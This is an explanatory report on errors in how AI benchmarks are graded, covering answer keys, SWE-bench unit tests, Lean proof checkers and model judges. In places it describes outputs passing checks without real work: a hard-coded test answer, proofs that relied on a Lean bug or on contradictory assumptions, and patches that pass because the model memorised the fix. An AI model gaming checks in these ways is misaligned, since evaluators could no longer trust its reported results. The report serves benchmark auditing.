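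Some false rejects happen because the checker crashes. Xin also tested a checker that tries a string match, then a numeric test, then algebra. It returned no verdict on 12.7% of the rewrites and accepted all the others, so its apparent accuracy depends on how the evaluation software scores a missing verdict.

Longer answers create more ways for checkers to reach different verdicts. In an example from *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), the key was a list of ten numbers, and the model gave all ten but split them between two boxes. One rule-based checker accepted this answer and two rejected it.

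### When the key is wrong

A checker can do all three steps perfectly and still mark a correct answer as incorrect because the key is wrong. Huang and colleagues' figures would not include this kind of specification error, since their labels record only whether a response matches the key.

In December 2026 Liang Yue and Eric Vance, of the University of Colorado Boulder, released an audit of MMLU, a well-known multiple-choice benchmark of academic subjects. They gave 5,406 of its questions to 12 models from three companies and looked for questions where all 12 chose the same answer but the key gave a different one. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they found 69 and settled 63, and the key was wrong in all 63. The models' shared answer was right in 61 of those 63.

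Unanimous disagreement is strong evidence against a key, but it misses many errors. An earlier expert review had corrected 85 of the keys to these questions, and the 12 models unanimously disagreed with only 34 of them.

Harder benchmarks seem to have more errors, probably because fewer people can check the answers. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert-level problems in many fields. They kept 668 as they were, revised 1,143 and could not settle 689. Models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the revised benchmark, and 30 to 40 points higher on the items where the question or key had been faulty. Frontier models attempted the questions as part of the review, so the new keys may favour answers that models give, although experts made the final decisions.

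Expert review before release can miss errors in a benchmark. Epoch AI had second reviewers check a random sample of problems from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard maths problems, and found errors in about 1 in 20. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

Some wrong keys come from a misreading that affects many questions at once. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes keys calculated as if value fell by the same amount each year, when it depreciated at a constant percentage rate. Others come from errors in the program that generates the keys. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) reports that the program for a benchmark of tax calculations left out a rule that a certain amount cannot fall below zero, and that restoring the rule changed 27 of 300 answers.

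Errors in the key lower the scores of strong models most. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that gets every question right scores 95%, and a higher score would be a reason to suspect that the model had seen the key in training. The errors may have little effect on how models rank, though. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a language model audited the key of a medical benchmark. Removing the 125 questions it flagged raised the scores of all 12 models by two to three points and left their order almost unchanged.

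Removing questions can also overcorrect a score. In the physics audit, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, but the second score covers only 116 of the original 202 questions. The number of correct answers fell from about 96 to 91, so the score rose only because the total shrank. Ansari and colleagues reviewed only questions that this model had failed on every attempt, so any flawed question it passed at least once would have stayed in.

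Their result on CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory, is more convincing. Experts repaired 29 of its 50 questions and dropped only one, and the model's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% with the same grader.

### Multiple choice

Multiple choice removes most of the difficulty of comparing answers. The evaluator lists the options, so the checker only has to match a letter, not rearrange or convert an answer.

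Software that grades multiple-choice answers still has to find the letter the model chose. Verma scored one model on 1,000 MMLU questions in four ways. Three gave scores between 75% and 77%. The fourth used the probability the model gave to each letter at the very start of its reply, where the chat format did not reliably put the answer. That score was 21%, lower than the roughly 25% expected from blind guessing among four options. The same kind of mismatch lowered another model's score by 12.6 points and a third model's by only 1.6.

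Small differences in scoring rules can also change a model's score. *The Metanym Game* (2026) rescored 12 models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, counting only answers that the model stated explicitly at the end. Three models' scores fell by between 1.5 and 3.5 points.

The main cost of multiple choice is that guesses pass. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses blindly among m options on the rest, its expected score is

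score = k + (1 − k) / m

On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest scores 70% on average. The extra 10 points are accurate if "correct" means choosing the right option, but if it means knowing the answer, the checker passes a quarter of the cases it should fail. Blind guessing also shrinks the gap between any two models' scores by a quarter, compared with the gap in what they know. Models often guess better than this, since one that can rule out two options has an even chance of being right.

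Epoch AI designed FrontierMath so that a model should have less than a 1% chance of guessing an answer without doing the mathematical work. The answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects.

### Which way the errors run

Checkers that compare open-ended answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones. A correct answer can take many forms, and the rules cover only some of them, while a wrong answer passes only if the rules treat it as equal to the key. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers on a standard set of maths problems and passed no wrong ones. In another study, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. That percentage also depends on how often the model is right, so on its own it is a poor measure of how often the checker accepts correct answers.

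Most of the checker's errors are correct answers marked wrong, so evaluators can find many of them by reading a sample of the rejected answers. Huang and colleagues automate this by sending rejected answers to a language model for a second check.

Loose rules can reverse the direction. The checker in Xin's audit that tries three tests in turn accepts an answer a against a key K if

|a − K| ≤ 0.0001 × |K|

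This checker requires an answer to be within 0.05 of a key of 500, so 501 fails, but only within 1 of a key of 10,000, so 10,001 passes. When Xin tested answers that were off by one, the checker rejected all of them for keys below 10,000 and accepted all 206 for keys of 10,000 or more. The other three configurations rejected every off-by-one answer.

A relative tolerance suits a measured quantity such as a voltage, but not a count, because a count that is off by one is wrong. A tolerance would also undermine a benchmark that uses large numbers to prevent guessing, since near misses would pass. Epoch AI's script instead requires an exact match or confirms that the submission equals the known solution.

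## Unit tests as graders of code

Many different programs can do the same job correctly, so a checker can't grade code by comparing it with an answer key, but it can run the code. A unit test calls part of a program with a chosen input and checks the result, and a set of these tests can act as a checker. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified grades code this way. Project maintainers often rejected code changes that passed its tests, and several groups have measured how often the tests are wrong.

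### How SWE-bench grades a change

SWE-bench takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts with an issue, such as a bug report, that the project's developers have already fixed through a pull request, a proposed change that contains the solution and tests for it. The benchmark gives an agent the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. The agent edits the code without seeing the tests, and its edit is called a patch.

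OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains how two sets of tests then grade the patch. The "fail-to-pass" tests fail on the old code and pass after the developers' fix, so they check whether the patch solves the issue. The "pass-to-pass" tests pass both before and after the fix, so they check whether the patch has broken anything else. In one task, a function crashes when given the text "(2*x)/(x-1)", and the fail-to-pass test checks that the same call now returns the right expression.

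A patch passes only if every test in both sets succeeds. If Tᵢ is 1 when test i succeeds and 0 when it fails, the verdict is

G = T₁ × T₂ × … × Tₘ

Adding a test can therefore turn a pass into a fail but never the reverse. Extra tests catch more wrong patches but may also fail more correct ones.

### A pass covers only the inputs tested

Passing the tests shows that the code gave the expected results on the inputs tested. A patch that hard-coded the answer for "(2*x)/(x-1)" would also pass that test but still crash on similar expressions.

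Adding test inputs helps only if the new ones can expose errors that the others miss. Zhu and colleagues give an example from KernelBench, a benchmark of code for graphics processors that tests programs on random inputs. One kind of function subtracts 2 from a number and returns the result if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. If the random inputs all lie between 0 and 1, the right output is always 0, so a program that always returns 0 would pass any number of tests. The researchers had a language model write more demanding tests, checked them by hand, and found that KernelBench overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points.

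Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, trace a further problem with SWE-bench to the origin of its tests. The developers wrote them to check their own fix, not to separate every correct patch from every wrong one. The tests can therefore miss mistakes that the developers did not make, or require details of the developers' fix that nobody else would know.

### Correct patches that fail

The original SWE-bench had many tests of the second kind. In one task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the issue reports that a function ignores one of its settings. The developers decided to retire the setting, and the test checks for a warning with the exact wording they chose in a discussion the agent can't see.

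In 2024, 93 software developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks for OpenAI, with three developers reading each task. They flagged 61.1% for tests that might fail valid solutions. OpenAI dropped any task in which at least one developer saw a serious problem, and built SWE-bench Verified from 500 of those that remained.

This strict screening still let many unfair tests through. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, all of which its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any that an engineer flagged. The reviewers found material flaws in the tests or description of 82 problems (59.4%). About 49 had "narrow" tests, which demand a particular implementation. About 26 had "wide" tests, which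 check for behaviour the description never asks for, and the other 7 had miscellaneous faults.

The tests for one problem from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, can reject a correct solution. In the issue, a user asks for Pylint's diagrams of program structure to use type hints, the notes in code that state what kind of value a variable holds, so that a diagram would show "a : String". The developers' fix added a helper function named get_annotation, and their tests import it by name, but the issue never mentions it. An agent could put the same logic in a function with another name and produce the diagram the user wanted, but the test file would stop with an import error before checking any diagram.

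The audit's example of a wide test comes from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. Its nthroot_mod function finds numbers x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. According to the task description, the function misses the root x = 0 when a is a multiple of p, for example when a = 17 × 17, n = 5 and p = 17. The developers' pull request fixed this issue and two others, and the tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

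Both are specification errors, because the tests demand something that the task never asked for.

Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, measured how unstated names affect results on another coding benchmark, SWE-Milestone. Of its 98 graded milestones, 25 have a test that depends on a name or file path that the task does not state and an agent could not infer. Units of code with such a test failed in 80.6% of runs, against 48.4% for comparable units without one. The affected units might be harder for other reasons, but when Ding withheld just one hidden name from the working reference solution, the tests failed to compile in 126 of 128 cases.

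Better task writing seems to prevent much of this. In four other benchmarks, Ding found the problem in a third or more of tasks where the descriptions were release notes or summaries by a language model, but almost never where the benchmark's makers had screened the tasks or written them to fit the tests.

### Wrong patches that pass

Zhu and colleagues describe a false accept from seaborn, a library for drawing charts. Its PolyFit function, which fits a curve to pairs of x and y values, mishandled missing values. A correct fix drops every pair with a missing value. A patch from an IBM agent instead drops missing x and y values separately, then raises an error if the two lists have different lengths.

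| Missing values | Correct fix | IBM agent's patch | In the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and y missing in the same rows | Fits the complete pairs | Fits the complete pairs | Yes |
| Only y missing in some row | Fits the complete pairs | Stops with an error | No |
| x missing in one row, y in another | Fits the complete pairs | Can match x values with the wrong y values | No |

The benchmark's test blanks out whole rows, so x and y are always missing together and the wrong patch passes.

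Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, estimated how common such cases are. They collected the 877 patches that three coding tools had used to pass SWE-bench Verified tasks and compared each with the developers' fix.

They first ran all of each project's own tests. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the pull request changed, so a patch can break something that another file covers. Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8%) failed a test that the developers' fix passes, not counting tests of coding style. Running these tests lowered the tools' scores by an average of 4.5 percentage points.

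Next, they had a language model write new tests that would give different results for a patch and the developers' fix. The model succeeded for 260 patches, or 29.6%. A difference is not always a mistake, so the researchers examined 77 of the 260 by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide on the other 51. One of the wrong patches was meant to fix a SymPy bug that rejected ordinary points for having "imaginary" coordinates. The patch switched off the check in the affected mode, so SymPy accepted points whose coordinates really were imaginary.

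Most of the undecided patches did something the issue neither required nor ruled out. One issue, from the plotting library Matplotlib, describes a crash when a user saves a figure object. The patch and the developers' fix both stop the crash, but after the figure is reloaded, its canvas is available under the developers' fix and empty under the patch, and the issue doesn't specify which it should be.

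To estimate the total, Wang and colleagues assume that the share of wrong patches in their sample holds for all 260. They add 23 patches that had failed the developers' tests without showing up in the second step:

(260 × 22/77 + 23) / 877 ≈ 11%

On this estimate, about 97 of the passing patches are wrong, and the tools' average score of 58.5% is about 6 points too high. The estimate counts every undecided patch as correct; if all of them were wrong, the share of passing patches that are wrong would be about 31%. More testing would not narrow that range much, because someone would first have to decide what the correct behaviour is.

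The 11% is the share of passing patches that are wrong, which differs from the share of wrong patches that pass. The three tools made 1,500 attempts in total, and 623 failed the tests. If all 623 were wrong, there were about 720 wrong attempts in total, and 97 of them, or 13%, passed the tests. The specificity of the tests would then be about 87%.

Yu and colleagues found a higher figure with newer agents. They took 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025 and used GPT-5 to write extra tests. Some of these tests ran code related to the fix that the original tests had never reached. For the others, GPT-5 wrote plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and then tests to catch them. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 patches, or 19.8%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

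Some of those rejections may be unfair. GPT-5 could see the developers' fix when it wrote its tests, and the researchers found that 53 of the 500 strengthened test suites required details specific to that fix. They corrected these suites by hand. Excluding those 53 tasks instead would reduce the rejections to 1,683 patches, or 15.2%.

Even their lead example is open to argument. The issue is a request to change how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. The developers' fix converts the password to text first. Twenty-five patches did not, so they would fail if the password were set as a number. The original tests use only text passwords. The new test catches a real difference, but a strict reader of the issue might call it a wide test.

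Estimates of false accepts also depend on how thoroughly researchers look for them. UTBoost, an earlier effort to add tests, rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches. The 11% figure is the safer estimate of clear mistakes because people confirmed the errors behind it, but it comes from older tools. The 19.8% figure probably includes some patches that reasonable developers would disagree about.

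### Reconciling the estimates of unfair tests

Published figures for unfair tests in SWE-bench Verified range from under 4% to nearly 60%, mostly because they use different denominators. Estimates come from OpenAI's audit, from Brand and Denain's *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (2025), written for Epoch AI, and from METR's study with project maintainers, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026).

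| Source | What the reviewers examined | Faulty | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently | 82 (59.4%) | At least 16% |
| Brand and Denain | 40 of the 85 issues that none of five top submissions solved | 14 (35%) | 5% to 10%, by extrapolation |
| METR | 27 issues on which a model's patch had failed the tests | 1 (3.7%) | Not estimated |

OpenAI's 59.4% figure applies only to problems that o3 struggled with. Unfair tests make a problem harder to pass, so an auditor who starts from failures will find many such tests. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the whole benchmark. By the audit's own standard, that is a minimum, because the audit did not cover the other 362 problems. Those probably have fewer faults, since o3 passed their tests reliably.

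Brand and Denain also started from failures. Applying their 35% to all the unsolved issues gives about 30 faulty problems, or 6% of the benchmark. They reach 10% by assuming the same rate for issues that only one or two of the five submissions solved. They aimed to be strict and treated this as an upper bound, but OpenAI still found more. OpenAI looked at a larger group of problems, and at least six engineers read each one, so they had more chances to notice a fault.

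METR measured something narrower, because its maintainers looked for good patches among those the tests had rejected. An unfair test would not show up if the model's patch was wrong anyway. The maintainers also turned down many of the human fixes, so they may have rejected some model patches that worked. The sample was also small, and one case in 27 issues is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 19%.

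The three results are therefore compatible. About one problem in six has a material flaw by OpenAI's standard, but a correct patch can still pass a flawed problem's tests.

### How models get past unfair tests

Unfair tests, like errors in an answer key, limit the score that can be earned honestly. If the 82 flawed problems were impossible, a perfect engineer could pass only the other 418, or 83.6%. The best published scores seemed to be levelling off just below that. According to OpenAI, they rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before its audit.

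Then Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic described in April 2026, scored 93.9%. Even if it solved all 418 other problems, it must have passed at least 51 of the 82 flawed ones on average. Most of the flawed problems, which OpenAI had called "extremely difficult or impossible", were therefore evidently possible to pass.

Skill or luck may explain some of these passes. An agent might guess what the developers called a function from the names around it, or repair related faults that the issue doesn't mention. Its model may also have been trained on the developers' fix, since SWE-bench's projects are public and AI companies train models on public code. Researchers call this contamination.

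OpenAI noticed it when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests require a new parameter named edit_only, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned the parameter by name and suggested that it was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", referring to versions of Django. The developers had added it in 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task in the benchmark in up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the developers' fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when the prompt identified the task only by its ID. GPT-5 could see the answers and might have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check for leaks and reviewed the strongest cases by hand. OpenAI published examples but no count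 of affected tasks, so the audit shows that contamination exists but not how much it raises scores.

Contamination matters more when the tests are unfair. On the Pylint problem, a model that writes a correct patch from the issue alone will probably fail, while one that has memorized the name get_annotation can pass. Across 82 such problems, two equally capable models could score as much as 16 points apart because of this. The memorizing model's patches may work, but its score is a weaker guide to how it would handle a new bug.

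Anthropic argues that memorisation does not explain Claude Mythos Preview's improvement. It had a Claude model compare every patch with the developers' fix and estimate the probability that the patch came from memory, while a separate rule checked for copied comments. It then removed the suspicious problems and recalculated the scores at many cut-offs. The new model stayed well ahead of its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, which had scored 80.8% on the full benchmark. At the company's reference cut-off, which removed 8% to 15% of the problems in each of three SWE-bench variants, the lead shrank by at most 3.5 points. The model made similar gains on private benchmarks.

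This is good evidence that the new model is better at coding than the old one. It is weaker evidence about the flawed problems, because the screening mainly checks for copied code, and remembering a single name can be enough to pass an unfair test. Anthropic did find signs of memorisation. In one case the model built and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the developers' fix at the end and reproduced the helper functions from that fix exactly.

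OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation after its later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too.

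## Proof checkers

A mathematical proof covers every case, unlike a unit test, which covers only the inputs someone tried. Lean, proof assistant software introduced in 2013, checks proofs step by step. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), it reduces the repeated manual checking that mathematicians do to catch small errors. Evaluators also use it to grade AI models because it checks the whole proof, not only the final answer.

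### How Lean reaches a verdict

Someone first writes the claim in Lean's formal language. The proof must then derive the claim from definitions, axioms and earlier theorems, in steps small enough for a machine to check. Suppose the claim is that the sum of two even numbers is even. A number is even if it is twice a whole number, so the two numbers are 2j and 2k for some whole numbers j and k. By an earlier theorem, 2j + 2k equals 2(j + k), which is twice a whole number and therefore even.

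A small program called the kernel checks every step and rejects the proof if any step fails. The check is the same whether a person or a language model wrote the steps. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms. A rejection is less conclusive, since the idea may be sound and the gap easy to fill.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) points out that the kernel cannot certify that the formal statement has the same meaning as the original problem. Most of the remaining risk is therefore specification error.

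The software around the kernel can also fail. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug could make Lean report success on a theorem that the kernel had never checked. At least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. Evaluators can guard against such failures by running the finished proof through separate checkers and listing the axioms it uses, since a proof that adds its own axiom can assume the answer.

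### Assumptions that contradict each other

One problem in CombiBench, a benchmark of 100 combinatorics problems, concerns an endless, repeating string of the letters a and b. A period is a shift distance that leaves the string unchanged. For example, "…ababab…" has periods 2, 4, 6 and so on, so its minimal period is 2. The problem assumes that the minimal period N is greater than 2ⁿ, where n is at least 1, and asks for a proof that at least n words have a certain property.

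To express that N is minimal, an early Lean formalization assumed that no natural number smaller than N is a period. Lean's natural numbers start at 0 and N is at least 3, so the assumption implies that 0 is not a period. This is wrong. 0 is a period of every string, because shifting a string by 0 places leaves it unchanged.

Anything follows from a contradiction. If P is true, then "P or Q" is true for any Q, and if P is also false, Q must be true. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give a short proof that derives the contradiction and then the desired conclusion, without any reasoning about words. The kernel correctly accepts this proof because the theorem is vacuously true, since no string satisfies its assumptions. Requiring 0 < N′ < N repairs the statement, and CombiBench now contains a corrected version.

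### How common the faults are

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five Lean benchmarks in 13 released versions, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks produced 4,833 warnings. For 398 of these, the software could certify a fault, such as a counterexample, contradictory assumptions or an improper axiom. More than half of the 398 were in one benchmark, ProverBench, where the checks found 199 axioms.

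Neither count is an error rate, because many of the versions are copies of one another, so the same fault can appear several times, and some warnings are harmless. The researchers labelled 55 of the ProverBench warnings by hand and found that 42 were real problems.

Many warnings come from Lean's arithmetic, which gives every operation a value. Dividing by zero gives 0, and so does subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers. In one problem, the task is to show that t² − 12t + 180, with t between 1 and 6, equals 160 exactly when t = 2. In Lean's natural numbers, 4 − 24 is 0, so the formula gives 180 at t = 2. The formal claim is therefore false, and no model can prove it, even though the intended claim is true.

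Such faults lower scores. The researchers corrected 20 faulty problems and tested two models on both versions. Neither model solved any of the original problems, which were unprovable, but one solved three of the corrected problems and the other solved two.

Other faults raise scores by making a problem easier, such as by omitting half of what it asks for. Pass rates fell when the researchers tested models on a corrected version of ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems. Faults that raise scores can partly cancel those that lower them, so a plausible overall score is weak evidence that the individual problems are sound.

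### Checking the statement

*Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) combines several ways of catching a bad formal statement. In back-translation, one language model translates the Lean statement into plain English without seeing the code's comments, and another compares the result with the original informal statement. A third model call compares the Lean statement with the original directly. A numerical check computes both sides of a formula at sample points. A vacuity check replaces the conclusion of a finished proof with a meaningless symbol. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, and the assumptions probably contradict each other.

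The vacuity check caught an error that every model-based judge in the study missed. The source listed the zeros of a function in order of absolute value, but the Lean version assumed that their real parts increased along the list. No such list can include all the zeros, because for any zero there is another with a smaller real part.

The table compares the full set of checks with a single call to GPT-5.5. The first test set comes from the researchers' own project, and the second contains graduate-level problems.

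| Test set | Accepted statements that were wrong: all checks | GPT-5.5 alone | Correct statements flagged: all checks | GPT-5.5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special functions | 4.8% | 15.7% | 45.1% | 17.6% |
| Beyond Compilation | 1.9% | 4.4% | 38.4% | 11.4% |
| ProofNet | 9.2% | 14.8% | 14.7% | 8.0% |

The full set lets fewer bad statements through but flags many more good ones. On the special functions, its Youden's J is about 0.53, against 0.73 for GPT-5.5 alone. This can still be worthwhile, because a person can review a flagged statement, while a bad one that passes may go unnoticed. Some of the flags also caught errors in the dataset's labels. In Beyond Compilation, experts found real defects in 61 statements labelled correct.

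Automatic checks appear to miss many faults in ProofNet. The ProofNet labels mark 204 of 367 statements as unfaithful to the original problem, whereas the automatic checks by Ammanamanchi and colleagues certified only five faults in the version they examined.

### A research proof that leans on other papers

Under the LeBrun–Salamon conjecture, every space of a certain highly structured kind is on a known list, the Wolf spaces. Daura Serrano, Gohr and colleagues (October 2026) proved this for spaces of up to 56 dimensions (14 in the quaternionic dimensions they use) in *The LeBrun–Salamon Conjecture Is True in Dimensions up to 56*. They also checked much of the result in about 240,000 lines of Lean.

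Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, lacked much of the geometry the researchers needed, so they assumed up to 17 results from the literature and wrote about 500 definitions. Lean's kernel confirms that the theorem follows from these, but people have to judge whether the assumptions are true and the definitions mean what they should. A language model reviewed 50 of the definitions and flagged seven. From this review, the researchers estimate that 40 to 50 of the total would take serious work to verify, although the model's rate would give about 70.

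They worried mainly that the theorem could be vacuously true, either because no space satisfied the definitions or because one of the borrowed results was false as written in Lean. Constructing a Wolf space in Lean would rule out the first possibility, but they have not done this.

When the code relied on 48 borrowed results, the researchers tested these assumptions with an agent running GPT-6 Astra. The agent spent several hours trying to refute one of the results or to prove the conjecture in quaternionic dimension 15, which the researchers believed was out of reach. A proof would have suggested that the assumptions contradicted each other. The agent found no proof, but it did find two wrong assumptions. One accurately translated a false statement in the literature, and the other did not match its source. The agent had not turned either into a proof of dimension 15, so a failed attempt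 to prove a result believed to be out of reach is only modest evidence that the assumptions are sound.

The researchers fixed both errors and replaced many of the other assumptions with proofs. They consider the result strong evidence for their theorem but no substitute for their own analysis. The Lean proof also differs from the written one in places and omits some of its intermediate results, so passing the checker does not verify every argument in the paper.

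### Proved, but proved what?

*ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) gives a theorem two scores from 0 to 4. One measures how completely the machine has checked the proof. The other gives credit only after a person has compared the formal statement with the original claim. If the original inequality covers all non-negative numbers but the Lean statement covers only numbers of at least 1, a complete proof of the Lean statement scores 3 on the first measure and 0 on the second.

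They applied this to ten projects in a campaign to find faster ways of multiplying very large whole numbers. The campaign's platform marked five projects "Proved", but only three of these had established their full claim, while the other two had proved special cases with fixed constants. The share marked "Proved" was higher among individual entries, at 254 of 289. A single auditor made the comparisons, so another might judge the borderline cases differently.

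In a separate session, the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash worked on one of the campaign's open targets and produced 21 theorems that the platform accepted. None brought the target closer to a proof, and two were about the wrong arrangement of the data.

Mickus and Petkevičius also explain that once the kernel has accepted all of an enormous proof, people auditing it need to read only the final statement and the definitions it depends on. A strange intermediate result cannot make the final theorem false.

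### The Riemann hypothesis

This division of labour worked at full scale in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, developed with Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Mathlib's formal version says that if zeta(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. The negative even integers are written as −2(n + 1) because n starts at 0 in Lean, the same convention that led to the error in the CombiBench problem.

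A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct on four grounds.

| Question | How the communities settled it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement express the Riemann hypothesis? | Experts in Lean and number theory vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
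| Does the code prove that exact statement? | Two independent programs compared its theorem with Mathlib's |
| Is every step valid? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted the exported proof |

Only the first question required people to read mathematics. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory. The checkers worked on an exported copy, so any malicious code in the original files could not affect them.

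Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker took 28 minutes and another took just over three. A third hit its default step limit on five files and passed them after Sutherland raised the limit. Older versions of two checkers returned no verdict because they did not support one construction in the proof. An evaluator who counted every missing verdict as a failure could have marked a correct proof as incorrect.

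The statement is a few lines long, but it depends on Mathlib's definitions of the zeta function and the complex numbers. Anyone who trusts the verdict also trusts the earlier review of those definitions. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the formal statement more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have tailored the statement to fit the proof.

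### Errors that human readers missed

A proof checker can also grade work that people accepted long ago. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote its original proof, which runs to roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce a complete Lean version, which is 43.1 million lines long.

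Formalizing the classification in Lean exposed errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing assumptions, but 34 departures from the published record were more serious. The largest concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, found a flaw in a published argument for the theorem and used a different one. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, notes that the theorem is true even though the proof was wrong. A grader who checked only the final answer would therefore have passed the flawed proof, as did the human readers who accepted it.

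The final statement of the classification of finite simple groups takes more work to read than the statement of the Riemann hypothesis. It names 18 infinite families of groups and 26 individual ones, and each needs a definition in Lean. If one definition were too broad, the list could include groups that do not belong on it, and Lean's kernel would still accept the proof.

### What a pass leaves out

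The kernel would give a proof of the Riemann hypothesis the same pass as a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, so the verdict doesn't show whether a result is important or whether its proof is readable or contains a new idea. Daura Serrano and colleagues note that a proof is meant both to certify a claim and to teach people something. The Lean and Mathlib communities were fully confident in Alpöge's proof but still looked forward to work that would explain its ideas. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to formalize mathematics but warn that doing it poorly would probably cause lasting damage. The kernel also rejects a proof with one small gap, although people who grade informal proofs on a scale could give it most of the credit.

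Few tasks can be graded this way, because someone must first write down exactly what counts as correct. Nobody has formally stated what makes a business plan or a reply to someone in distress correct. Some software has a formal specification, but writing one is hard. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite seL4, the core of an operating system, whose developers had to revise its specification repeatedly to match the behaviour they intended. Even in mathematics, formal statements often do not exist yet. Mei and Douglas, working with AI agents, needed two person-months to formalize about a tenth of a standard reference work on mathematical functions.

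## Language models as graders

A rule-based checker marks a correct answer wrong if its rules don't cover the form of the answer, and it can't grade an essay or an explanation. A language model can match "3 hours" to an answer key of "180 minutes" without a rule for converting units, and it can read pages of prose for a fraction of the cost of a human grader. Researchers now use model graders widely, often without checking them. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) cites an analysis of language-generation research which found that fewer than 8% of the studies using a model grader explicitly validated it against human judgement.

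### From prompt to verdict

The evaluator's software gives the grading model a prompt containing the question, the output and the grading instructions, usually with a reference answer or rubric. The model replies, perhaps after some reasoning, and the software extracts a verdict. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested this method on 600 answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, gave to questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Each grader received the question, Gemini's answer and the verified reference answer, and had to return "true" or "false" in a fixed format.

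Extracting the verdict from a grader model's reply can go wrong. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models grade feedback on students' programs and lost 9.7% of the verdicts because replies left out a field or did not line up with the feedback under review. Simple repairs, such as reading "incorrect" as "invalid", cut the loss to 3.5%. When the 14 graders voted, the repairs also reduced the largest error in any tested model's score from 14.8 points to 4.8.

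### Wording, model and reasoning

Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested 60 combinations of ten grading models, three levels of prompt detail and two levels of reasoning effort. Accuracy averaged 96.5%, and the worst combination reached 92.7%. These figures are probably a little high. At least 90% of the combinations agreed on 553 of the 600 answers, and the researchers used that shared verdict as the correct label. They settled only the other 47 by hand. A mistake that nearly every grader made would therefore count as a correct verdict.

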